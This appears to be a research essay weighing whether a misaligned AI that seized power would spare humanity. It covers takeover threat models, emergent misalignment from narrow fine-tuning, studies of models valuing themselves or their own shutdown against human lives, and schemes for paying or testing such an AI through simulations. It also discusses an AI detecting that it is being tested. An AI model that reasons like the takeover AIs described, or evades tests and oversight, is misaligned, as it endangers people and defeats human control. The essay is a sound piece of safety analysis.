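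A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that developers could study the mechanisms behind human social instincts and copy them without repeating the evolution that produced them. That is a reasonable plan for building a kind AI, but it gives less reason to expect a misaligned AI to care about people, because its developers either didn't try this or didn't succeed.

### Whether kindness would last

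An AI that started out kind might not stay that way. Soares describes an AI that is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When it notices that it doesn't feel the same about people it can't see, it could resolve the inconsistency by extending its niceness to everyone or by dropping it. People are similarly inconsistent when they would rescue a child drowning in front of them but ignore a distant one. Soares thinks small differences in how an AI resolves such conflicts could greatly change what it ends up wanting.

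Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, took this further in the 2023 exchange by comparing caring about existing creatures to caring about the gods and spirits that people once believed in. People came to think about the world in a way that left no room for the gods, without becoming cruel to them. Habryka thought it more likely than not that, after enough reflection, he himself would give existing creatures no more weight than others that could exist.

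Christiano replied that this was really a prediction about people, and he didn't believe that thinking for longer would make them lose 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. Even if an agent did lose that much, what remained might be enough. An agent that began by devoting a millionth of its resources to weaker creatures would still devote a hundred-millionth, which is ten times a billionth. To make a difference, reflection would have to remove the preference almost entirely or change what it was for.

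Christiano did find one argument for unkind AI compelling. Evolution shaped human motives mostly before people were clever enough to see through them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. He conceded that an AI would stop being kind if it trained long enough on cases where kindness was a significant disadvantage. For example, an AI that trained on war games might lose points whenever it spared an opponent. But he thought the argument failed if kindness wasn't a disadvantage in training, and an AI gains nothing from being unkind in most tasks, such as fixing software or proving theorems.

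### AI systems that take over are not typical

An AI that has taken over is less likely to care about people than AIs in general. Takeovers happen mostly when alignment has gone badly, which is also when an AI is least likely to care.

Suppose that 90% of powerful AI systems care slightly about people, and that 10% of those take over, compared with 60% of the systems that don't care. Among 1,000 systems, 90 of the 900 that care take over, as do 60 of the 100 that don't. So 90 of the 150 takeovers, or 60%, are by an AI that cares slightly. In the table, the starting figure stays at 90% and the takeover rates vary.

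| Takeover rate among AI systems that care | Takeover rate among those that don't | Share of takeovers in which the AI cares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 20% | 82% |
| 10% | 60% | 60% |
| 1% | 60% | 13% |

Caring slightly about people would not by itself do much to stop an AI from taking over. An AI that wanted to spend a billionth of its resources on people could take over, spend that share on them and keep the rest. Takeover rates would differ between AIs that care slightly and AIs that don't care at all mainly if something else, such as careful training, made an AI both more caring and less likely to seize power.

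How much they differ depends on where caring comes from. If it is a by-product of messy preferences and of learning from human writing, as Christiano suggests, well-aligned and badly aligned AI systems could have it almost equally often, as in the first two rows. If developers achieve it only when alignment goes very well, the last row is closer to the truth. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes took the second view. The commenter argued that so much has to go right for caring to survive in a superintelligence that developers who managed it would probably also have prevented the takeover.

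Other commenters thought the main disagreement was over what misalignment would look like. An AI that learned a distorted version of what its developers wanted might still care about people to some degree. There is little reason to expect this of an AI whose goals are unrelated to its developers' intentions and that only pretends to share them.

Redwood Research's estimates assume a takeover, so they should already account for this selection effect. They put the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that it has a motive large enough to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on this at perhaps 30%. Both figures include motives that come from others, such as payment from aliens, so the chance that the AI itself cares could be lower. The commenter put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that training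 would produce one at about 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give no figure in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, but call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

The selection effect should be larger for strong motives than for slight ones, because an AI that cared a lot about people would have more reason to respect their wish to stay in charge. The 30% estimate is therefore harder to defend than the 85% estimate.

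### How current models weigh human lives

The 2023 exchange was mostly about possible minds in general. A commenter on a later summary of it suggested focusing on the kind of AI that developers are likely to build, which is trained on human language and then trained further to be helpful. Experiments since 2025 have measured some of these models' values.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and asked which one they would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

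P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts a difference in value into a probability. If x's average value is one point higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model chooses x about 76% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). Mazeika and colleagues also found cases in which models valued themselves above people. That is worrying, but a model could value itself above people and still care about them slightly. Most people value their own lives above a stranger's and would still give up a billionth of their income to save the stranger.

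*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these values stay the same across different tasks. The study used five models and 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions of the world, sums of money and the model's own shutdown. Each model made its choices in response to a bare question and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Together with a related test about countries, the study collected more than 1.2 million choices.

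The overall ranking of outcomes barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Human life was also one of the areas where the order of outcomes changed most. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions when it wrote a school essay, but in none of them when it answered the bare question.

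Variation this large matters a great deal for deciding whether to trust a model with medical or military choices, but much less for whether an AI would care about people slightly. A model could give human life a hundredth of its usual weight and still be far above a billionth. The variation does suggest that these models have no single fixed set of values, so it is hard to predict which values a more capable successor would keep.

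All these results also come from hypothetical choices, put to systems that developers trained to give answers people approve of. A model that cared about people could give the same answers as one that had only learned to sound caring. Christiano suggests that rewarding an AI for appearing kind might make it really kind, but such rewards also make real kindness harder to detect.

### How narrow training can change a model's values

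Other experiments test whether a model's good behaviour in different areas tends to fail all at once. They use fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model a little more training on a narrow subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a 2025 discovery, called emergent misalignment, that fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

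*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured the effect in three models narrowly trained in medicine, finance or sport. Each answered 168 questions on other subjects eight times, for a total of 1,344 answers per model.

| Subject of the narrow training | Misaligned answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.8% |
| Finance | 34.5% |
| Sport | 27.3% |

The *Persona Subspace* experiments traced the effect to a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity that existed before the fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This suggests that the model had already learned something like a bad character from its original training, and that the narrow fine-tuning brought it out.

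If a more capable AI were similar, a training mistake that made it willing to seize power could also remove its concern for people. That would make the selection effect strong. But the evidence is mixed, because about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in the table were not misaligned, even after the training that caused the problem.

The effect may also be less robust than these figures suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. Differences in answer length also explained much of why a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

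*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that what people write about AI can be self-fulfilling, making the models that learn from it better or worse aligned. If so, stories about murderous machines could be one source of a model's bad character, and stories about considerate machines could be a remedy.

Developers also try directly to train AIs to care about people. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to care about the people they interact with and others their actions affect. Such a document is evidence of what the developer intends, and an AI is more likely to care to some degree if its developer tries to make it care than if the developer ignores the matter. But if an AI trained this way took over anyway, at least part of the training would have failed, and we couldn't tell from the document which part.

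Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time as 95% nice. Its motives may produce very different behaviour once it has far more options. None of the models in these experiments had the power to reshape the world or could have gained anything by letting people die. So although the experiments are good evidence that ordinary training can produce systems that consistently rank saving lives above many other things, they are weak evidence that this ranking would survive years of further training and a superintelligence's reflection on its own goals.

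### Preferences about people that would kill them

The argument that a tiny preference for human survival could save people also applies to a tiny preference against it, which could kill them. Christiano thought an AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, might be too impatient to delay its expansion, or might just not like humans very much.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems have no intrinsic reason to want to dominate or exterminate people, and that the practical danger is inadvertent harm while they pursue goals that users give them. This is a fair answer to the assumption that intelligence brings a will to dominate. But an AI without that desire could still be indifferent to people, which would be fatal after a takeover. The fine-tuning experiments also show that training can produce bad behaviour that nobody intended.

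An AI's accidental goals are also likely to involve people, because its training is full of them. An AI that learned to seek approval might value approval for its own sake. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brains so that they approve of it, and counts this as death if the rewiring makes them very different people without their informed consent. The commenter who doubted that training would produce real caring expected a similar outcome, in which crude simulations of people praise the AI around the clock.

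An AI could also like people but prefer an improved version. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an optimised copy, which he didn't count as sparing us. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even people who love nature might remove its most painful parasites if they could. A commenter made the same point about dogs, which people like but have reasons to make prettier, cleaner and more obedient. So a forecaster could give a high probability to an AI caring about "something like people" and a low probability to anyone alive today surviving.

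Soares said the exchange with Christiano had moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to warp existing people in a direction it preferred instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in 1,000. Whether that outcome counts as survival depends on how much the AI changes people and on whether they would accept the changes.

Redwood Research considers hostile or distorted preferences a small part of the risk, estimating that they add about an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction if AI takes over. One reason these figures are low is that an AI that reflected carefully on its goals would probably end up wanting something less specific than a particular fate for the people alive at the time. But a wish to keep those people alive is just as specific, so reflection could remove it too. We therefore need another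 reason to expect kind preferences to outlast hostile ones, such as that developers reward AI systems for helping people far more often than for harming them.

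## Whether slight caring would be enough to keep people alive

Suppose that an AI has taken over, has nothing to fear from people, and cares slightly about them. Keeping them alive would delay its expansion, which would probably lose it less than a billionth of the resources it could reach. An AI that reserved even a small share of its wealth for people could accept that loss. An AI that put a fixed value on their lives might not keep them alive, because even a tiny fraction of such vast resources could be worth more to it than that value.

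### A share of wealth or a fixed value

Some donors give a fixed share of their income to charity, and an AI might likewise spend a fixed share of its resources on people. Even if that share were only a billionth, the amount would grow as the AI's resources grew. Other people put a fixed value on what they care about. Someone might pay $50 to save a stray dog but not $5,000, however much money they have.

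Placing a fixed value on each human life could fail to keep people alive. If an AI loses one unit of value for each human death and gains 1,000 for each star it can use, eight billion lives are worth eight million stars to it. A galaxy of 100 billion stars is worth 12,500 times as much.

The AI loses galaxies through delay, never through a direct choice between people and a galaxy. The expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies out of reach each year, or roughly 9,500 stars a second, so this AI would wait at most about 14 minutes for people. The table shows how much it would have to value each person to accept longer delays.

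| Delay | Stars lost | Value of each person needed to accept the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 8 million | 0.001 stars |
| One day | 800 million | 0.1 stars |
| One month | 25 billion | 3 stars |
| One year | 300 billion | 38 stars |
| Three years | 900 billion | 113 stars |

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover, thinks an AI could probably move everyone into shelters in under a month. It could keep that time short by expanding at full speed until it had the factories to build the shelters, then pausing while people moved in. He thinks leaving the Earth intact would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. The AI would therefore have to value each person at up to three stars to build the shelters, and at up to 38 stars to accept a year's delay to leave the Earth intact. It could then look after people by giving them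 a whole star forever, and would lose only 1,000 of the eight billion units they are worth to it.

A commenter on the notes argued that slight caring therefore wouldn't, by default, be enough to keep people alive. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents fills the pantry with peaches rather than giving apples 1% of the space, unless they get tired of peaches or want variety. Similarly, an AI that likes people a little but likes galaxies more would always choose the galaxies.

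Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming a taste for variety. He would call the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference, whereas by slight caring he means that the AI would give up between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, even after learning how much it could do with them. He added that even fairly utilitarian people, who try to do the most good overall, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens for their planet if leaving them alone took so few resources. An AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would do both, because it would see no reason to favour creatures just because they were using the matter first.

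His definition answers the charge of a fallacy, but it leaves open how likely an AI is to care in this way. The commenter thought it described people well but was a poor fit for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting more of whatever the training measures. Someone else thought a mind whose wishes took so little account of quantity would be much less capable, but that seems too strong, since an AI could reason well about quantities and still have one wish that didn't depend on them. The human evidence isn't very strong either, because nobody has ever had the chance to gain a galaxy by killing, and people have often killed for much less land.

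Whether keeping people alive looks like a large or a small sacrifice depends on how an AI cares about them. An AI that placed a fixed value on people would compare their lives with the computing it could do with the matter they need. One commenter assumed that each person needs about eight tonnes of matter to live in minimal comfort. On a rough estimate of how powerful computers could become, a computer made from that matter could do as much work in one second as all of today's computers could do in three billion years. The commenter concluded that no AI would keep people in their bodies. But an AI that gave people a share of its wealth would consider only what fraction of its resources they needed, and eight tonnes each for eight billion people is about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass.

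### Satisfying people's wishes in the wrong way

An AI could also set aside enough resources for people but use them badly. In a 2023 exchange with Christiano about "pseudokindness", Soares accepted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in exactly the right way. But he thought there were many ways to satisfy the preferences of weak creatures, and that most of them would not leave people recognisably themselves.

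An AI that cared slightly about people might grant their every wish within a budget, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It might satisfy a baby's wishes and never let it grow up. It could follow what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want after long reflection, and each choice leads to a different future. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI might build a small world that satisfies people's spite as fully as their love, or rule forever by the values of the 2020s. They also suggest it might leave uploaded minds alone in a simulated world, where the first person to master the system becomes a permanent dictator.

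These examples are illustrations, not predictions, and people stay alive in several of them. Permanent rule by the values of the 2020s, for example, would be an existential catastrophe without mass death. The examples are therefore better evidence that slight caring would produce a bad future than that it would fail to keep people alive.

Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He expected that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it about friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. If he is right, humans, the only intelligent species we have observed, tend to reshape the creatures they help, and an AI that resembled us might do the same to people.

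Christiano replied that most people would try something else if they learned that the creatures hated their help. He thought some utilitarians might go ahead anyway, but considered them unusual. He argued that respecting someone's preferences usually involves respecting their independence in practice, so an AI wouldn't need a complete theory of what people ideally want to avoid killing them. Soares answered that he wasn't imagining creatures who objected. He argued that because people's preferences are inconsistent, they might agree to each small change and end up as something they would initially have refused to become.

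One participant in the exchange suggested that an AI unsure of what people want could leave them alone. This seems the best answer to Soares, because it requires little understanding of human preferences. But leaving people alone on an intact Earth is the option that delays the AI most, and it works only if the AI wants to respect people more than it wants to improve them.

Human respect for other creatures' wishes has limits too. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined a planet of conscious aliens who believe they are morally obliged to build a machine that will turn them and their children into paperclips. The commenter predicted that many people would demand violent intervention, even though the aliens would strongly object to any interference. An AI might find some ordinary feature of human life just as appalling.

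Small wishes could also lead an AI to replace people or to use the Earth for something else. One commenter noted that a plush toy can satisfy some of the desire for a pet, so an AI that liked having people around might settle for imitations. Another argued that if an AI's small wishes determine what happens to the Earth, it might act on one to make the planet more beautiful or its economy bigger, which could kill everyone. Greenblatt answered that even an AI that destroyed the Earth for such a reason could easily keep people alive somewhere else.

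### Impatience, competing wishes and neglect

A month's delay is a small loss only to a patient AI. If an AI would give up no more than a billionth of everything it values for people's sake, it would wait a month for them only if it discounted the future by less than about one part in 80 million a year. An AI that wants distant galaxies has to be patient, because its ships would take millions of years to reach them. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away. At a discount of one part in 80 million a year, Andromeda would lose only about 3% of its value to the AI during a journey at nearly the speed of light. An impatient AI would care mostly about what it could soon do in the Solar System.

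Greenblatt thinks impatience would also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal that people offer it now. One participant in the 2023 discussion suggested training AI systems to be patient, so that the delay from sparing the Earth would matter less to them. If Greenblatt is right, this could make takeovers less deadly but more likely. Another possibility raised in the discussion was that an impatient AI might freeze people and revive them later, or leave them to survive in an unpleasant environment for a while. Either would probably delay the AI's industry less than protecting the whole planet would.

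People might also be one of a vast number of things that an AI cares about equally. If it divided its resources among ten billion such things, people would get a ten-billionth. Because galaxies are moving out of reach, the AI would lose about that share of its resources if it delayed expanding into space by a little over six months, which is probably long enough to build shelters. With a trillion such things, people's share would allow a delay of only about two days, which might be long enough to scan people's brains but probably not to house them.

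Some of those wishes could concern animals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that counts all living things almost equally and so builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes described a less extreme AI, which cares about people no more than about whales or chimpanzees. Protecting all of them would take far more effort than protecting people alone, because the AI would have to preserve or untangle whole ecosystems. Greenblatt thought an AI would more naturally give people's preferences extra weight, but accepted the point.

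An AI's concern for animals could also help people. If the AI puts a fixed value on each creature, billions of animals make an intact Earth more valuable to it, so it will accept a longer delay to protect the planet. People lose out if the AI divides a fixed share of resources among all creatures, or if it decides that the animals would be better off without people.

Finally, an AI might care enough to act but never get round to it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that take little effort but are unrelated to their other work. A company may prefer that nobody steps on the ants outside its office and still never assign anyone to prevent it. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

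One commenter thought an AI would probably neglect people, and gave two arguments. The more plausible one is that people complicate every plan that has to work around them, so an AI would have to keep doing extra calculations for as long as it shared a planet with them. The other is that even considering how much sunlight to leave for people would take more computation than the sunlight was worth. This is hard to believe, because the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries more than 8,000 times as much power as humanity uses, and an AI would need to make the decision only once.

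An AI carrying out a long plan also has many chances to change its mind. The commenter who compared peaches with apples imagined an AI that decides what to do with one galaxy at a time and chooses somewhat at random, usually picking what it likes best. If it gave up a galaxy for a preserved Earth once in every billion choices, it would do so about 20 times across the 20 billion galaxies within reach. But if each choice took ten steps to carry out, with a 50% chance at each step of switching to something it liked more, only one in 1,024 of those plans would be completed, and the chance of even one preserved Earth would be about 2%. This model is crude, because the real Earth needs protection once, near the beginning, and a competent AI would probably not be so easily distracted. But it illustrates why an AI's quick answer to a question about human lives may be a poor guide to what it would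 do over many years.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects rogue AIs to behave much less rationally. He argues that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious persona. Some rogue superintelligences might therefore not work out how many galaxies they would lose by sparing people. He gives the example of an AI that runs a physics experiment whose results upset its whole understanding of the world, and then sets out to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. This is a reason to doubt any argument based on how little an AI would give up by sparing people, but probably not a strong one, since an AI would need to plan well for a long time to take over the world and keep control of it.

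### What counts as death

Forecasters who agree about what an AI would do can still disagree about whether anyone survives. An AI that cared slightly about people might put them in shelters or a zoo, upload them with or without their consent, store copies of them, or let the present generation be the last. The table compares how Greenblatt and Soares classify these outcomes. A dash means Soares gave no clear view.

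| What happens to people | Greenblatt | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| They live in shelters or a zoo | Alive | Alive, but the future is ruined |
| They lose their bodies and live as uploads, which they accept on reflection | Alive | Dead in most people's eyes |
| They lose their bodies and live as uploads, which they would never accept | Dead | Dead in most people's eyes |
| The AI stores copies of them and never runs them | Dead | Dead in most people's eyes |
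| The AI turns them into very different people without their informed consent | Dead | Perhaps not dead, but little better off |
| The AI prevents births, and the last person dies of old age within 300 years | Extinct | – |

These classifications can change a forecast considerably. Suppose that in 100 takeovers, the AI kills everyone and keeps no copies in 30, stores copies that it never runs in 10, runs uploads that people would accept on reflection in 20, and leaves people physically alive in the other 40. Greenblatt's definition gives a 40% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks people die with their bodies would say 60%, and someone who counts every stored copy as a survivor would say 30%.

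Greenblatt said counting all uploads without informed consent as deaths would make little difference to his numbers. He thought that once an AI was firmly in power, keeping people physically alive would take at most about 1,000 times as many resources as uploading them, which would still be very few. He also expected that most of the effort to keep people alive would come from a wish to give them what they want, and many people don't want to lose their bodies. Christiano similarly thought the difference between uploads and bodies mattered for an AI willing to devote a trillionth of its resources to people, but that nobody would have to die if it was willing to devote a billionth. Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic, and said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

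Forecasters also have to decide whether stored copies of people count as alive. One commenter argued that an upload the AI never runs is as good as dead, and Greenblatt agreed. But he thought running a few uploads would take so few resources that an AI with any reason to do it probably would. An AI might also wait a billion years before running them, so a forecaster who counts stored copies as deaths needs a cutoff for how long the AI can wait.

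Consent is hard to judge when the AI controls the alternatives. A commenter gave the example of an AI that offers people death, a modest life in a shelter, or a far richer life as an upload. Most might choose to be uploads, but only because the AI had taken away the life they had before. If the AI was confident that people would be content after a month's thought, it might not ask them. Another commenter expected many people, including religious people who hope for an afterlife, to find such a future more frightening than an ordinary death.

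An AI that prevents births can cause extinction without killing anyone. But Greenblatt doesn't count humanity's end as extinction if people understand the choice and make it for themselves.

### Permanent disempowerment as the likely outcome

The 2025 essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AI development continues on its current course, people will probably survive and live well but never regain control of the future. It mainly assumes that AI systems will care at least slightly about human welfare. It compares this with how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People might not give the octopuses much, but they wouldn't want them to die out or suffer if they could prevent it safely and with almost no effort.

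The essay also explains why such an AI would not treat people the way people treat farm animals. Farm animals suffer because people get something useful out of them, and wild species die out largely because protecting them is expensive or hard to coordinate. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would have no reason to make them suffer, and it could protect them easily. It could also manage whatever resources it gave them extremely well. People's main shortage would be of matter and energy, which would limit how far their minds could grow and how long their civilisation could last.

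According to the essay, the remaining risk of extinction comes mostly from the period before AI systems have an overwhelming advantage. That period could be long, because the first AI systems able to develop technology without human help might refuse to build superintelligence until they knew how to do it safely. One reader thought this unlikely and expected them to want faster progress. If the essay is right, a long period of near-equality would give people and AI systems more time to fight.

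Another objection was that the predicted outcome is fragile. If the AI valued people slightly less, they would die out, and if it valued them slightly more, they would share power. This seems wrong for an AI that gives people a share of its resources. A ten-billionth would probably be enough to keep them alive, and a share ten million times larger, a thousandth, would still leave them with very little power. The objection is stronger for an AI that puts a fixed value on people, because there is a single point at which the loss from delay exceeds that value.

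A third reader doubted that an AI trained on human data would treat people well, given how people have treated indigenous populations and other species. The author replied that humanity is much harder to overlook than any one species or group, and that protecting it would take few of a superintelligence's resources. This is a reasonable answer if the AI has firm control, but the same reader pointed out that people wouldn't get to choose what kind of existence the AI preserved.

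That is a serious concern because the essay defines "the future of humanity" as everything that develops from present civilisation, which eventually need not include any biological humans. The author accepted in the comments that a sufficiently stingy AI might let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AI systems playing the part of human society for the first new children. Under the essay's definition, humanity would have survived, even though everyone alive at the time of the takeover had died.

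## Whether outsiders would pay an AI to spare people

Even an indifferent AI might keep people alive if somebody else paid it to. The payer could be an alien civilisation that the AI meets later, or a human civilisation in some other part of reality that kept control of its own AI and wants to help those that didn't. It could also be whoever runs the simulation that the AI may be in, if they are testing how it treats people. Greenblatt gives trade incentives a 75% chance of motivating an AI to keep people alive, while Soares expects them to matter much less. The disagreement is entirely theoretical, because nobody can yet test how a superintelligence would respond to such an offer.

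### Selling people to aliens

Aliens are the simplest case, because the AI could meet them. An AI spreading through space might run into a civilisation that has something the AI wants, such as territory. If the AI had scanned people's brains before killing them, it could trade the scans. Storing them would take so few resources that even a small chance of a trade might justify it.

The AI would probably have to wait a long time for a buyer. By one estimate, the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, because closer ones would probably have reached Earth already. Soares thinks some aliens would give people a pleasant life out of kindness, but that others, who might want people for different reasons, would bid too. He describes the likely result as weird rather than nice. If the AI kept people only as stored copies until the sale, forecasters who don't count a copy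 as a survivor would say that everyone had died long before it.

One commenter noted that aliens might care about people's physical survival, and would then have a reason to pay for living people instead of scans. But the AI would have to foresee this while people were still alive, millions of years before anyone paid.

### Cooperation without contact

The other two payers could never negotiate with the AI, so any deal would have to be an acausal trade. In such a trade, parties who can't communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do.

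Suppose two people sit in separate rooms. Each can keep $1 or give it up so that the other receives $10. Whatever the other person does, each is a dollar better off keeping the money. But if they are exact copies of each other and know it, they will make the same choice. They get $10 each if they both give and $1 each if they both keep, so each has a reason to give, although neither choice causes the other.

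Trading partners have to predict each other well, but they don't have to be copies. A successful civilisation might work out what sort of AI took over elsewhere and whether that AI would spare people in exchange for something it wants. If so, the civilisation would build some of what the AI wants in its own part of reality. The AI would spare people because it predicted that someone was doing this.

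Evidential cooperation requires less knowledge of the other party, because an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what similar reasoners elsewhere will choose without modelling any of them in detail. An AI that wants paperclips might spare people because doing so suggests that similar reasoners who hold power elsewhere will make some room for paperclips. An agent that considers only what its actions cause would see no reason to do this.

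These deals require the other party to exist somewhere. Many people who discuss them accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality continually splits into branches where chance events turn out differently. People might keep control of AI in some branches and lose it in others. A universe large enough to contain many civilisations like ours would also provide other parties.

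### Ten planets for sparing the Earth

David Matolcsi turned the idea into a concrete offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). The earliest version he knew of was Rolf Nelson's 2007 post on the SL4 message board. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a similar idea "anthropic capture", in which an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave in ways the simulators would reward.

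Nelson's version relied on threats to deter the AI. A critic on LessWrong objected that a rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. Anyone who simulated the AI would then find it pointless to threaten it. Matolcsi's version relies on payment instead of threats.

He proposes that if people ever build an aligned superintelligence and settle much of the universe, they should simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulators watch what it does. To pass their test, before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real, it has to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave people unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the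 real universe, while one that fails gets at best a computer to run on.

A young AI that has really taken over can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability that it is, and suppose that it values every planet equally and gives up one planet by sparing the Earth. It gains ten planets if the world is simulated and loses one if the world is real, so sparing people pays when

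10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11

The AI therefore only needs to think there is about a 9% chance that it is being tested. It may become confident that its world is real once it has settled other galaxies, because simulating so much would be hard, but by then it will already have changed its code.

Matolcsi would reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still pay two planets if the AI permanently left some people alive and free. The table shows the same calculation for these smaller payments, again assuming the AI gives up one planet.

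| What the AI does | Payment | Sparing the survivors pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alive and free | 10 planets | 1/11 (9%) |
| Kills half of humanity, then leaves the rest alone | 5 planets | 1/6 (17%) |
| Kills nearly everyone, then leaves a small free population | 2 planets | 1/3 (33%) |

The offer has the least influence during the takeover. Matolcsi accepts that an AI would still use weapons of mass destruction if they made it more likely to win, because a better chance at the whole universe is worth far more than a few planets. If 10²¹ stars are within reach, raising the chance of success by one in a trillion is worth a billion stars. The offer therefore gives more reason to expect some people to survive than to expect few deaths.

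Ten planets would also be far too little if sparing people delayed the AI's expansion, because a month's delay would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy. Matolcsi says the simulators should find out how much an AI expects to lose and give it significantly more than that.

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of reality would compare the total payment with the total loss, however many simulations the payment is spread across. A million simulations that pay ten planets each are worth the same to it as one that pays ten million planets. Matolcsi agrees but would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason more simply and consider only how likely it is to be in one.

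### Why an AI wouldn't cooperate out of goodwill

Soares argued in 2022 that decision theory does not imply that a misaligned AI would treat people well. He was answering people who hoped that an AI with a sophisticated decision theory would be generous to its creators. Such an AI can cooperate with parties it can't communicate with, but only when doing so furthers its goals.

Soares gives the example of an AI playing against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The AI takes advantage of the rock, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever the AI does. Soares thinks people who release an AI are in much the same position as the rock. They can't read the AI's mind well enough to tell whether it would later keep a bargain, so they can't make its release depend on that, and the AI gains nothing by keeping one.

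He also considers a plan in which the AI gives people half the universe and they use part of that half to reward simulated copies of the AI. If the rewards take up 1% of the universe, the AI ends up with 51% by cooperating and 100% by taking everything. The rewards come out of what the AI gave people, so they can't be worth more to it than what it gave up.

Matolcsi accepts this argument but says it doesn't apply to his proposal, which asks for one planet and offers in return resources from worlds where people kept control. He also agrees with Soares that people shouldn't threaten an AI. Soares expects a capable AI to ignore threats, because giving in would encourage more of them. Matolcsi wants even the simulated AIs that fail the test to end up glad they exist. Soares still sees a threat if the AI cares mainly about its own experiences, since it might prefer that nobody had created the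 simulated copies.

Soares also doubted that people could fool an AI about whether its world was real. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run today, and an AI could check by attempting an enormous calculation. This is a good objection to testing AI systems in simulations now, but it is weaker against simulations run by a civilisation that controls many galaxies, especially since a young AI couldn't know how much computing power exists outside its world.

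### How often people would have to succeed

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares raised a more serious problem, which is that successful civilisations may be too rare to pay for all the failures. Suppose that people keep control in a share q of relevant worlds and misaligned AI systems take over in the rest. Each AI loses a share c of its resources by sparing people, and each successful civilisation pays out a share s of its own. If all these worlds have equal resources, the AI systems gain from the deal as a group when

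qs > (1 − q)c

The table uses Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses one part in five billion of reachable resources.

| Worlds where people keep control | Share of their resources they must pay to cover a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 part in 560 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 part in 5,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | One fifth |
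| 1 in 10 billion | More than they have |

Matolcsi thinks people would readily give as much as one part in ten million. That would make up for a year's delay if people keep control in at least one world in about 500. If aliens are competing for space, he estimates that a year's delay could lose as much as one part in 100 million, and people would then have to keep control in at least one world in 11.

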